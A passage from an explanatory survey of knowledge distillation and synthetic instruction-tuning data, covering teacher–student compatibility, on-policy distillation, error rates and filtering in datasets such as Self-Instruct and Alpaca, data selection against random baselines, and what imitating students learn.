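Here *D* is a teacher's set of answers, *r* is their average score from a reward model, and *L* is the average loss of the untuned student, with weights θ, on those answers. A high loss means that the student assigns the answers low probability. The constant β, which Xu and colleagues set to 3, controls how much the loss lowers the measure. Suppose one teacher's answers score 10 with a loss of 0.8, and another's score 9 with a loss of 0.5. The measure is 10/3.4, or 2.9, for the first teacher and 9/2.5, or 3.6, for the second, so the second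 ranks higher even though its answers have a lower reward score.

To test the measure, they compared its ranking of the teachers with the ranking of the resulting students, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. CAR's correlation averaged 0.89 over the five base models, but the reward score alone averaged 0.87, so compatibility, measured this way, added little. With a weaker reward model, CAR did slightly worse on average than the reward score alone (0.798 against 0.804). The paradox may be real for some pairs of teachers even if this formula doesn't explain it well.

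### Evidence from reasoning models

Xu and colleagues did not test mathematics, and GPT judges scored everything, so their ranking partly reflects which teachers' styles those judges score highly. Work on reasoning models avoids that problem, because mathematical answers are either right or wrong. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which built an open dataset of reasoning examples, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the much smaller QwQ-32B as teachers. R1 scored higher than QwQ on several tests, by up to 23 points, but models trained on QwQ's answers were more accurate by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics.

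In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired eleven teachers with five base models. Each teacher wrote three sets of long solutions to 5,000 problems. R1 scored 91 on the mathematics tests, and the smallest student, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 29.6 after training on its solutions. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of R1's size, scored 87, but the same student reached 33.3 after training on its solutions. For the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, the two teachers were about equally good. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 88 but was the second-worst teacher for all five students, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a reasoning style unfamiliar to the students.

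In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used only questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly, so mistakes on the training questions couldn't explain why some teachers were worse than others. Higher teacher accuracy still didn't reliably mean higher student accuracy. Two correct solutions to the same problem can therefore differ in how much a student learns from them.

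There is less agreement about what makes one of them better. Yang and colleagues argue that a good solution should surprise the student, but not too much. They divide the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})}$$

A token's rank is 1 if the student gave it the highest probability, 2 if it gave it the second highest, and so on. The ratio is the rank divided by the surprisal, and lower is better. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.95 has a rank of 1 and a surprisal of only 0.05, so its ratio is about 20. A token ranked 300th, with a probability of 0.001, has a ratio of 43. The best tokens lie between these extremes. For example, a token ranked second with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.9. The measure's average correlation with student performance was 0.86.

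Hu and colleagues prefer answers that would require a smaller change to the student's weights. They estimate this change from the probability the student assigns to the answer and from its internal representations of the question and answer. They then choose at random among the correct answers with the lowest estimates, and repeat the estimate as the student improves. On six tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 60.3 with their method, against 56.8 with the next-best method and 46.9 with the ratio of Yang and colleagues. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, since Hu's students had already been instruction-tuned and Yang's had not. Both support matching answers to the student, but they don't establish how to measure a match.

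### Training the teacher

Instead of choosing among existing teachers, a developer can train one to suit the student. In Li, Yu and Xiong's *Montessori-Instruct* (2024), the teacher was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and the main student was the base model. The teacher first wrote about 10,000 trial examples. For each one, the student took a single training step on that example alone, and Li and colleagues measured how its loss changed on a reference set:

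$$I(x, y) = L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid m) - L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid m')$$

where *m* is the student before the step and *m′* the student after it. A positive value means that the example helped. They paired helpful instructions with harmful ones generated from the same prompt and used DPO to make the teacher favour the helpful kind. The trained teacher then wrote 10,000 new examples, on which they trained the student from scratch.

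After two rounds, the student won 56.8% of length-corrected comparisons with a student taught by the untrained teacher. A student taught by the far stronger GPT-4o won 55.0%. The difference was larger on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, where the two students scored 7.1 and 5.9 out of 10. The small teacher still relied partly on a stronger model, because the reference set consisted of the GPT-4 answers from Peng and colleagues.

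It's less clear that the teacher learned what this particular student needed. Data from a teacher trained for a 1.1-billion-parameter student also improved four larger students from other families. The instructions it learned to favour, such as planning a delivery across a congested city, were simply richer than those it learned to avoid, such as explaining artificial intelligence in 100 words. Training the teacher on which answers helped the student, instead of which instructions did, worked less well. The method adds about six seconds of computation per example, and Li and colleagues did not test it beyond 10,000 examples.

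### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Even when the teacher's answers suit the student well, the student learns from the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54 near the start of a long calculation, the training answers don't show it how to recover, because a good teacher almost never makes that slip. The student carries on from 54, and each new error takes it further from anything it saw in training.

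On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on its own text. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given each token. In the simplest version, as *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) sets it out, the feedback on a token is

$$\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with *q* the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the feedback is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the feedback is a mild +0.2.

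The negative of this quantity, averaged over the student's own text, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't. Forward KL, the older choice, penalises the student for not covering everything the teacher might write, though a small model may be unable to cover it all. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that reverse KL often gave better but less varied answers, and that the best choice depended on the task. Their students were T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had 3 billion. In summarisation, translation and arithmetic, training on the students' own text improved them about twice as much as older forms of distillation did. The students had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning,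 because the teacher's feedback is of little use on nonsensical text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the student's own successful attempts, is like playing without a coach and learning only whether you won. In on-policy distillation, the student also plays its own games, but the teacher grades every move. In one example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and forgets that they melt. The teacher penalizes most heavily the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from what the student has already written.

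On-policy distillation also takes relatively little computation. Thinking Machines Lab first tuned Qwen3 8B on 400,000 examples written by QwQ-32B, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken about two million examples and between 9 and 30 times the computation. Qwen also reported a higher score with less computation, reaching 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

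*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only if teacher and student have similar patterns of thinking and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already met in training. A teacher's higher test score alone is not enough. It is a separate question whether the teacher's scoring of the student's output passes on its dispositions as well as its skills.

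### Where recent models get their answers

Some recipes still rely on written answers but update them. For its instruction-tuning data, *Olmo 3* replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, much as Peng and colleagues had done with Alpaca's answers. For the version of the model that answers directly, the developers removed any reasoning from the source data.

Others train on written answers first and use on-policy distillation afterwards. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes this order for the smaller Qwen3 models, whose teachers have 32 and 235 billion parameters. *Typhoon-S* (2026) uses it for a Thai model. During the on-policy stage, each training step randomly uses either the student's own answer or one from a fixed dataset, and the teacher provides its probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

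Mistral's choice of teacher for its small models depended on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher for the base model than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3. For instruction tuning, a version of Medium 3 that had gone through preference optimisation was always a substantially better teacher than one that had not.

In the largest projects, the teacher is often no bigger than the student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. More than ten specialists then teach a single student, which minimises

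$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$$

on its own text, where π_Ei is the *i*-th specialist and *w_i* its weight. DeepSeek uses this in place of a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. It also compares probabilities over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because feedback on the chosen token alone is noisy and often makes training unstable. Storing so many probabilities would be impractical, so the system stores the teachers' last internal states and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) follows a similar plan on a smaller scale, with one specialist per category of task. Its specialists and student all start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights.

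Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds the same arrangement in several other models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Specialists that share the student's starting point are probably about as compatible with it as a teacher can be. In GLM-5, the teacher is an earlier checkpoint from the same line of models, and distilling from it restores abilities that later training had eroded. Cursor's Composer 2.5 has no separate teacher. The model receives a hint about how to behave, and is trained to match the resulting probabilities without the hint.

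## How many of the generated examples are wrong, and can filters remove them?

A generated example can be bad in four ways. The instruction may not make sense, the input may not suit it, the answer may be false, or the answer may be true but not do what the instruction asked. For example, if the instruction is "Give three tips for staying healthy", an answer with two sound tips would fail only in the last way.

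Wang and colleagues hand-checked a sample of the Self-Instruct data they had generated with GPT-3. They drew 200 instructions at random, with one example for each, and one author marked every part.

| Part of the example | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Instruction makes sense as a task | 92% |
| Input suits the instruction | 79% |
| Answer is right and does the job | 58% |
| Everything passed | 54% |

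An answer counted as good only if it was correct and did what the instruction asked. By that standard, 42% of the examples had a bad answer. Only another 4% had a good answer but a fault elsewhere, which left 54% with no fault. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move that 54% by about seven points either way.

The marking also looks lenient. One answer that passed, on how to tie shoelaces, tells the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times. Another is a short Python function that uses the random module without importing it, so it would fail if run as printed. Some rejected answers are obviously wrong, such as a fragment of program code in reply to "What is your salary?" Others take some knowledge to reject. One, about buying a car anonymously with bitcoins, has the seller sign the buyer's payment with the seller's own private key, but only the owner of the bitcoins can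 sign a valid payment.

Wang and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still be useful, because most have the right format or are partly correct. GPT-3's large improvement after tuning on this data supports their argument, at least for learning to follow instructions.

### Faults in Alpaca's data

Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, was a better model than GPT-3, but its mistakes are easy to find. *Donkii* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. One instruction is to find the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The teacher's answer is 6.4, with the working "34/5=6.4". The sum is right, but 34/5 is 6.8. Another instruction is to summarise a New York Times article about the rise of AI, with only a web address supplied. The teacher couldn't open web pages, but its answer gives the article a title and a summary, so a student trained on this row learns to describe documents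 it hasn't seen.

To see which faults were common, Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca examples that volunteers had changed or removed when cleaning the dataset, and compared each with a similar example from the cleaned version. Three annotators had to agree on which of the two was worse, which left 146 faulty examples. Of these, 77 contained noise, such as placeholder text or an answer that repeated the instruction. Another 29 required an image, a web page or something else that a text-only model cannot use. Of the rest, 14 had wrong facts or sums, 13 had other incorrect answers, and 13 had instructions that left out necessary information. These counts are weak evidence of how common errors are in Alpaca as a whole, because the sample came only from examples the volunteers had changed or removed.

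A random sample gives a better idea of how many examples are wrong. In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 professional language experts go through 6,000 Alpaca examples, which took 129 working days including quality control. The experts first set aside 1,088, mostly because a crucial part was missing or the subject was too specialised for them. They then revised 46.8% of the rest.

That share is similar to Self-Instruct's, but the experts applied a much higher standard. They revised any answer that scored below 95 out of 100 on criteria that included a warm tone and rich detail. Only 6.7% of the revised answers mainly needed a correction of fact, calculation or common sense, which is about 150 answers, or 3% of those examined. The real figure is probably higher, because the experts had set aside the specialised examples and another quarter of the revisions were rewrites that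 could involve fluency, relevance or logic. The share of bad examples in Alpaca could be a few percent or nearly half, depending on what counts as wrong.

Later teachers make fewer mistakes. Chevalier, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Science Tutors*, generated 78,000 dialogues about textbook chapters and found that GPT-3.5's contained more factual errors than GPT-4's and sometimes wandered off the subject. Test scores give a rough idea of how often the teachers of 2025 are wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91 on the mathematics tests that Yang and colleagues used, so it would get about one in eleven training problems of similar difficulty wrong. A developer can infer very little from that score about how often the model's health advice is wrong.

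### How filters work

The simplest filters are rules that match patterns in the text. Besides the rules described earlier, Self-Instruct removed examples that had the same input but different answers. The volunteers who cleaned Alpaca used text patterns to find problems such as empty answers and inconsistent formats. A rule can easily find the Alpaca row with a request for a company logo and "<nooutput>" as its answer, and another could flag every input that contains a web address. Rules like these would not remove the mean of 6.4, because the sentence containing it is well formed.

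A judge model might catch a division error, since it receives the whole example with a prompt asking for a score and can redo the division. A reward model can also score examples, but it gives no reasons. Its scores may be better for removing bad answers than for finding the best ones, since in the experiment by Xu and colleagues only the lowest-scoring answers made a clear difference to the student.

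Another approach uses a model's own difficulty in learning an example. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained small T5 models on the data and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to each token of an answer. They averaged it over the *L* tokens of the answer and the *E* passes through the data:

$$P = \frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e}\sum_{t} p_t^{(e)}$$

A low average marks an answer as suspicious. To test this, the researchers ranked examples from most to least suspicious and computed the average precision, which is high when the real errors are near the top. On a dataset with artificially added errors, the best score was 84, compared with 50 for a random order. On Alpaca's natural errors, it was 55, compared with 45. A wrong number in a fluent sentence changes the average very little, and an unusual but correct answer can have as low an average as a wrong one.

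Developers can also ask the same teacher a question several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose a teacher gets a type of problem right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. If it answers five times, at least three of the answers will be right 94% of the time. This works for short answers, such as the mean of five numbers, but two long answers almost never match word for word. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) therefore compares the individual facts in long answers. It uses the most and least consistent answers to each question as the preferred and rejected answers for preference optimisation. Choosing answers by length instead made the trained models less factually precise.

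The most reliable filter is to check answers by running code. One line of Python shows that the mean is 6.8. For a coding instruction, the developer can run the teacher's program on a set of tests, and for a mathematics problem with a known result, a program can compare the teacher's final answer with that result. Running the password function would have exposed the missing import that the Self-Instruct annotator overlooked.

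Some errors still get through. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and if the teacher also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. A solution can also reach the right number through faulty steps, which the student then learns.

### How many errors survive a filter?

Suppose that 20% of a dataset of 10,000 examples is wrong. A filter removes 70% of the wrong examples (its hit rate) and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). Of the 2,000 wrong examples, 600 remain. Of the 8,000 good ones, 7,200 remain. The filtered dataset has 7,800 examples, of which 600, or 7.7%, are wrong. In general, with *e* the original error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of errors left is

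$$e' = \frac{e(1-h)}{e(1-h) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

If *h* and *f* are equal, the filter is no better than discarding examples at random, and the error rate stays where it was.

A stricter filter also removes more good examples. Suppose the developer raises the threshold until the filter removes 95% of the wrong examples and 80% of the good ones. That leaves 100 wrong examples and 1,600 good ones. The error rate falls only from 7.7% to 5.9%, and the dataset shrinks to less than a quarter of its previous size.

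The filter's results also change when the teacher improves. If only 5% of the examples are wrong before filtering, the original filter removes 350 wrong examples and 950 good ones. The error rate falls to 1.7%, but nearly three quarters of the removed examples were good.

Running a second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two filters make independent mistakes at the same rates, 180 of the original 2,000 wrong examples and 6,480 good ones remain, and the error rate drops to 2.7%. But if the second filter misses the same kinds of errors as the first, it may remove none of the 600 wrong examples that passed the first. If it still discards a tenth of the good examples, the error rate rises to 8.5%.

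### Mistakes that the judge shares

The main weakness of a judge model is that its hit rate, which is an average over all kinds of mistakes, will be much lower for mistakes it would have made itself. Suppose the teacher has learned that Dar es Salaam is still the capital of Tanzania. A judge trained on similar text may have learned the same error, in which case it will mark the answer as correct. Asking the teacher five times doesn't help, because it will give the same wrong answer each time. The 94% in the earlier example depended on the errors being independent.

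Chevalier and colleagues found a way to give the judge information it may lack. They had 17 science researchers write 834 questions about textbook chapters, along with the key points that a good answer should contain. In one question, a student complains that an equation in the chapter looks inconsistent with Einstein's *E* = *mc*². A model replied that the two were consistent, which is true. But the key points said that *E* = *mc*² holds only for an object at rest, which the reply had left out, so GPT-4 gave it 1.5 out of 3 for correctness. Without key points, GPT-4's grades agreed less well with those of the researchers. The key points were especially useful when GPT-4 was grading its own answers, as one would expect if a judge tends to miss its own mistakes. (Judges may also simply favour text from related models, which is a separate problem.)

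Someone has to write the key points, though, and that gives up much of the saving that made generated data attractive. For mathematics and code, one known result or set of tests can check any number of solutions. But a program can't check open-ended answers, such as health tips, against a single reference, because thousands of different answers would be acceptable. A tip can also be true in general but wrong for the person asking, and a long answer can be right except for one clause. Even the expert annotators in *Donkii* sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds in discussion. Chen, Li and colleagues, whose filter is the best-known example of using a judge, point out that stronger teachers write eloquent wrong answers that are harder for people to notice.

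### AlpaGasus: keeping 9,000 examples out of 52,000

In *AlpaGasus* (July 2023), Chen, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT score all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 for accuracy and explain each score. They kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) that scored at least 4.5.

ChatGPT's scores evidently measured detail and polish as well as accuracy, so a lower score did not mean that an answer was wrong. The teacher's answer to an instruction to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, "Animal: No, it's a vegetable", scored 2.0. But a sound comparison of commercial and investment banks scored 4.0 because it lacked more specific examples, while a list of drinks that included milkshakes twice scored 4.5. When Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, only 13,721 reached 4.5, and it is hard to believe that the other three quarters were inaccurate.

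Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 examples, using Alpaca's training settings. GPT-4 then compared their answers to 730 instructions from four test sets with those of models trained on all 52,002 examples. Each pair of answers was shown in both orders, because judge models tend to favour a particular position. The models trained on the smaller dataset did better on all four sets. They also beat models trained on 9,229 examples drawn at random. In a smaller test, three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 instructions. The model trained on the filtered data won on 63, lost on 33 and tied on 64.

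Standard tests showed smaller differences. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Test | 9,000 at random | 9,000 selected | All 52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

On MMLU the full dataset was better by two points, and on DROP and HumanEval the differences are too small to mean much. Training on a sixth of the data therefore gave about the same scores, and it took 14 minutes instead of 80. But it isn't clear that the gains in GPT-4's comparisons came from removing errors. A threshold of 4.0 removed the lowest-scoring quarter of Alpaca, which presumably included most of the worst answers, yet the resulting model beat the full-data model on only two of the four test sets and had no advantage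 on the other two.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 88% of the examples that mentioned common programming languages, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82% of all examples. Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's lack of improvement in coding.

To avoid such losses, Liu and colleagues repaired examples instead of discarding them. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters on the experts' heaviest revisions and used it to rewrite nearly all of Alpaca. The share of examples that ChatGPT rated as high quality rose from 17.7% to 78.9%, and a student trained on the rewritten examples beat other versions of Alpaca on four test sets. The average answer also grew from 44 words to 143, which may explain some of the improvement, since judge models often rate longer answers higher.

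### Does selection beat chance?

Answer length was a surprisingly good filter. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) picked the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, without checking their quality. A Llama 2 model trained on them beat one trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had scored highest, whether GPT-4 or Google's PaLM 2 was the judge. GPT-3.5 had scored most of the long examples only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded those.

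The judges probably favored long answers to some extent, but long answers also seem to be better training material than short ones. Zhao and colleagues' model also beat one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had selected or written, even though the two models' answers were about equally long. In 425 comparisons, people who had been told to ignore length preferred Zhao and colleagues' model to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

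A fairer test compares a selection method with random choice on several datasets. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, did this with four methods, including AlpaGasus scoring and picking the longest answers. They used four datasets, more than 60 set-ups and several tests of the student. No method consistently beat random selection. One of them, Cherry, which favours instructions that are difficult for a model, was the best way to choose 5,000 examples from the human-written dataset Dolly but the worst way to choose 10,000. In GPT-4's comparisons, only DEITA, which combines quality scores with a check that the chosen examples differ from one another, always beat random selection. On a test of whether a model can recognise which of two answers follows an instruction, training on the full dataset worked better than training on any selection.

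Selection also costs money. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring Alpaca with ChatGPT costs $12.66, while training on all of it costs $15.60. Running Cherry costs $111.

Other comparisons on larger datasets gave similar results. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), no method for choosing 10,000 examples consistently beat random choice by more than one percentage point, and most results fell within the range of five random draws. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. They didn't test scoring by a judge model, but they tested several measures that need less compute. The table shows the average score of a Llama 2 student with 7 billion parameters on seven tests.

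| How the examples were chosen | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| At random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Difficulty score used by Cherry | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to the target task (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Several methods did worse with the larger pool, although having more good examples to choose from should help a good method. Choosing the examples with the highest loss did worst, which fits the finding in *Donkii* that low-probability answers are more likely to be errors. A pool of 5.8 million has more of these extreme cases to select.

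The exception was RDS+, which compares the model's internal representation of each example with those of a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the developer's target task. It had an advantage over random selection because it chose a separate dataset for each test. But it also came first when Ivison and colleagues used it to choose a single dataset of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. RDS+ doesn't check whether answers are correct. An arithmetic problem with a wrong answer probably has a similar representation to one with a right answer, so a developer would still have to run the calculation to check it.

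## What does a student learn by imitating a stronger model?

A student trained on a teacher's answers follows instructions much better than its base model. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether it also gains some of the teacher's ability or mainly learns to write like the teacher. Reading the student's answers doesn't settle the question, because a confident, well-organised answer can be convincing even when it is wrong.

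### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups reported that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training base models on ChatGPT's answers. They used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Their main dataset was a broad mixture of about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a corpus that compares ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 to 150 million tokens.

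About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' and ChatGPT's answers to 255 instructions, without knowing which was which. About 70% of the time, they rated the student's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's. Their ratings levelled off quickly as the amount of training data grew, but kept rising with the size of the base model. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

However, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on the standard tests MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (factual questions answerable from Wikipedia). Training on more ChatGPT data didn't help, but using a larger base model did. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

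| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow dataset in the last row closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Part of this gain may come from format. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, so a student that has learned to chat can lose marks for a correct answer inside a long sentence. The narrow dataset's answers were only a few words long, which would have taught the student to answer briefly. The drop from 20 to 15 therefore doesn't prove that the student forgot anything, but these scores give no evidence that the broad data taught it new facts.

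The students had learned ChatGPT's style well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used one 83% of the time, so the student had almost no room left to improve on this measure. In one example, the student was asked to explain how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. Like ChatGPT, it wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

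Gudibande and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. They thought it unreasonable to expect otherwise from a dataset roughly a thousandth the size of the base model's training data. They acknowledged that they had collected their data in fairly simple ways and that better methods might change the result.

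### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning.

LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, tuned on exactly 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. No stronger model wrote the answers, so LIMA tests the effect of tuning without imitation.

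On 300 instructions, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. The model probably already had some ability to hold a conversation, since 30 examples seem too few to teach it from scratch.

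Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less reliable than commercial products, and that an unlucky random sample or a hostile instruction could produce a poor answer. A more serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence consists of ratings by people or models, and such raters had missed the factual weakness of models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school-level mathematics problems, then tested both on problems with right answers. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24% of the time.

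They also varied the number of examples *D* and found that accuracy *P* roughly followed a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Each doubling of the data thus multiplies accuracy by about the same factor. Formatting mistakes fell sharply within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. The hypothesis seems to describe style fairly well but not reasoning.

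### Students that learned to reason

Orca was an early reply to the critics of imitation, and *TraceForge* (2026) places it in a line of work that leads to DeepSeek-R1. Orca beat other open models, which is a weaker result than catching up with its teacher. It was also trained on different instructions from earlier student models, so its success doesn't show how much the teacher's explanations contributed.

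The students of DeepSeek-R1 are better evidence. R1 writes out long reasoning before its final answer, often checking its work and trying another approach. DeepSeek tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table compares these six models with R1 and with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests difficult science, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

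| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
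| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Style can't explain these scores, since the tests check answers with a program or an answer key. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, though it did much worse on science and programming.

DeepSeek also tried to get the same improvement without a teacher, by training the base model Qwen2.5 32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the student of the same size. R1's examples therefore taught the student something that the base model didn't learn through its own attempts, at least in a run of that length. However, the base model's original training data may already have included similar reasoning. For another experiment, DeepSeek chose an older Qwen model to rule this out.

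### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The ChatGPT imitators and the R1 students differed partly in how narrow their goals were. The imitators trained on whatever people had asked, and their developers hoped for improvement on every kind of task. The R1 students did best on one kind of task, solving problems step by step. Training on the 6,000 factual examples had already shown in 2023 that narrow imitation worked better.

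Another explanation is that the R1 students could learn from the teacher's working. Suppose an example asks for 17 × 24. If the answer is only "408", the student has to learn to produce that number in one step. If the teacher writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easy and the same procedure works for other numbers. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that carries out tasks on websites completed 41.5% of them when its training data included the teacher's full reasoning, and 33.6% when it included none. Cutting each piece of reasoning off after 250 characters was worse than removing it, at 26.8%, possibly because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that full reasoning doesn't suit every student.

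Checking the answers may matter less than one would expect. DeepSeek curated its examples, while the ChatGPT imitators trained on whatever ChatGPT had written, whether or not it was correct. But Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that training on solutions with wrong answers had little effect on a student's performance. The structure of the reasoning, such as its use of reflection and backtracking, mattered much more. A student can apparently learn how to work through a problem from an example with a wrong answer. This wouldn't apply to facts, because there the student has to learn the answer itself.

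The base models had also improved. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares R1's students with Qwen2.5 models tuned on s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. On MATH, the s1K student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 43%, compared with 82% for R1's student of that size. With 32 billion parameters, the scores were 87% and 91%. A strong base model thus needed few examples to do well on moderately difficult problems, much as LIMA's hypothesis would predict. On the harder AIME problems, though, the larger s1K student scored 37%, compared with 83% for R1's student of the same size.

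### How true answers can teach a model to invent

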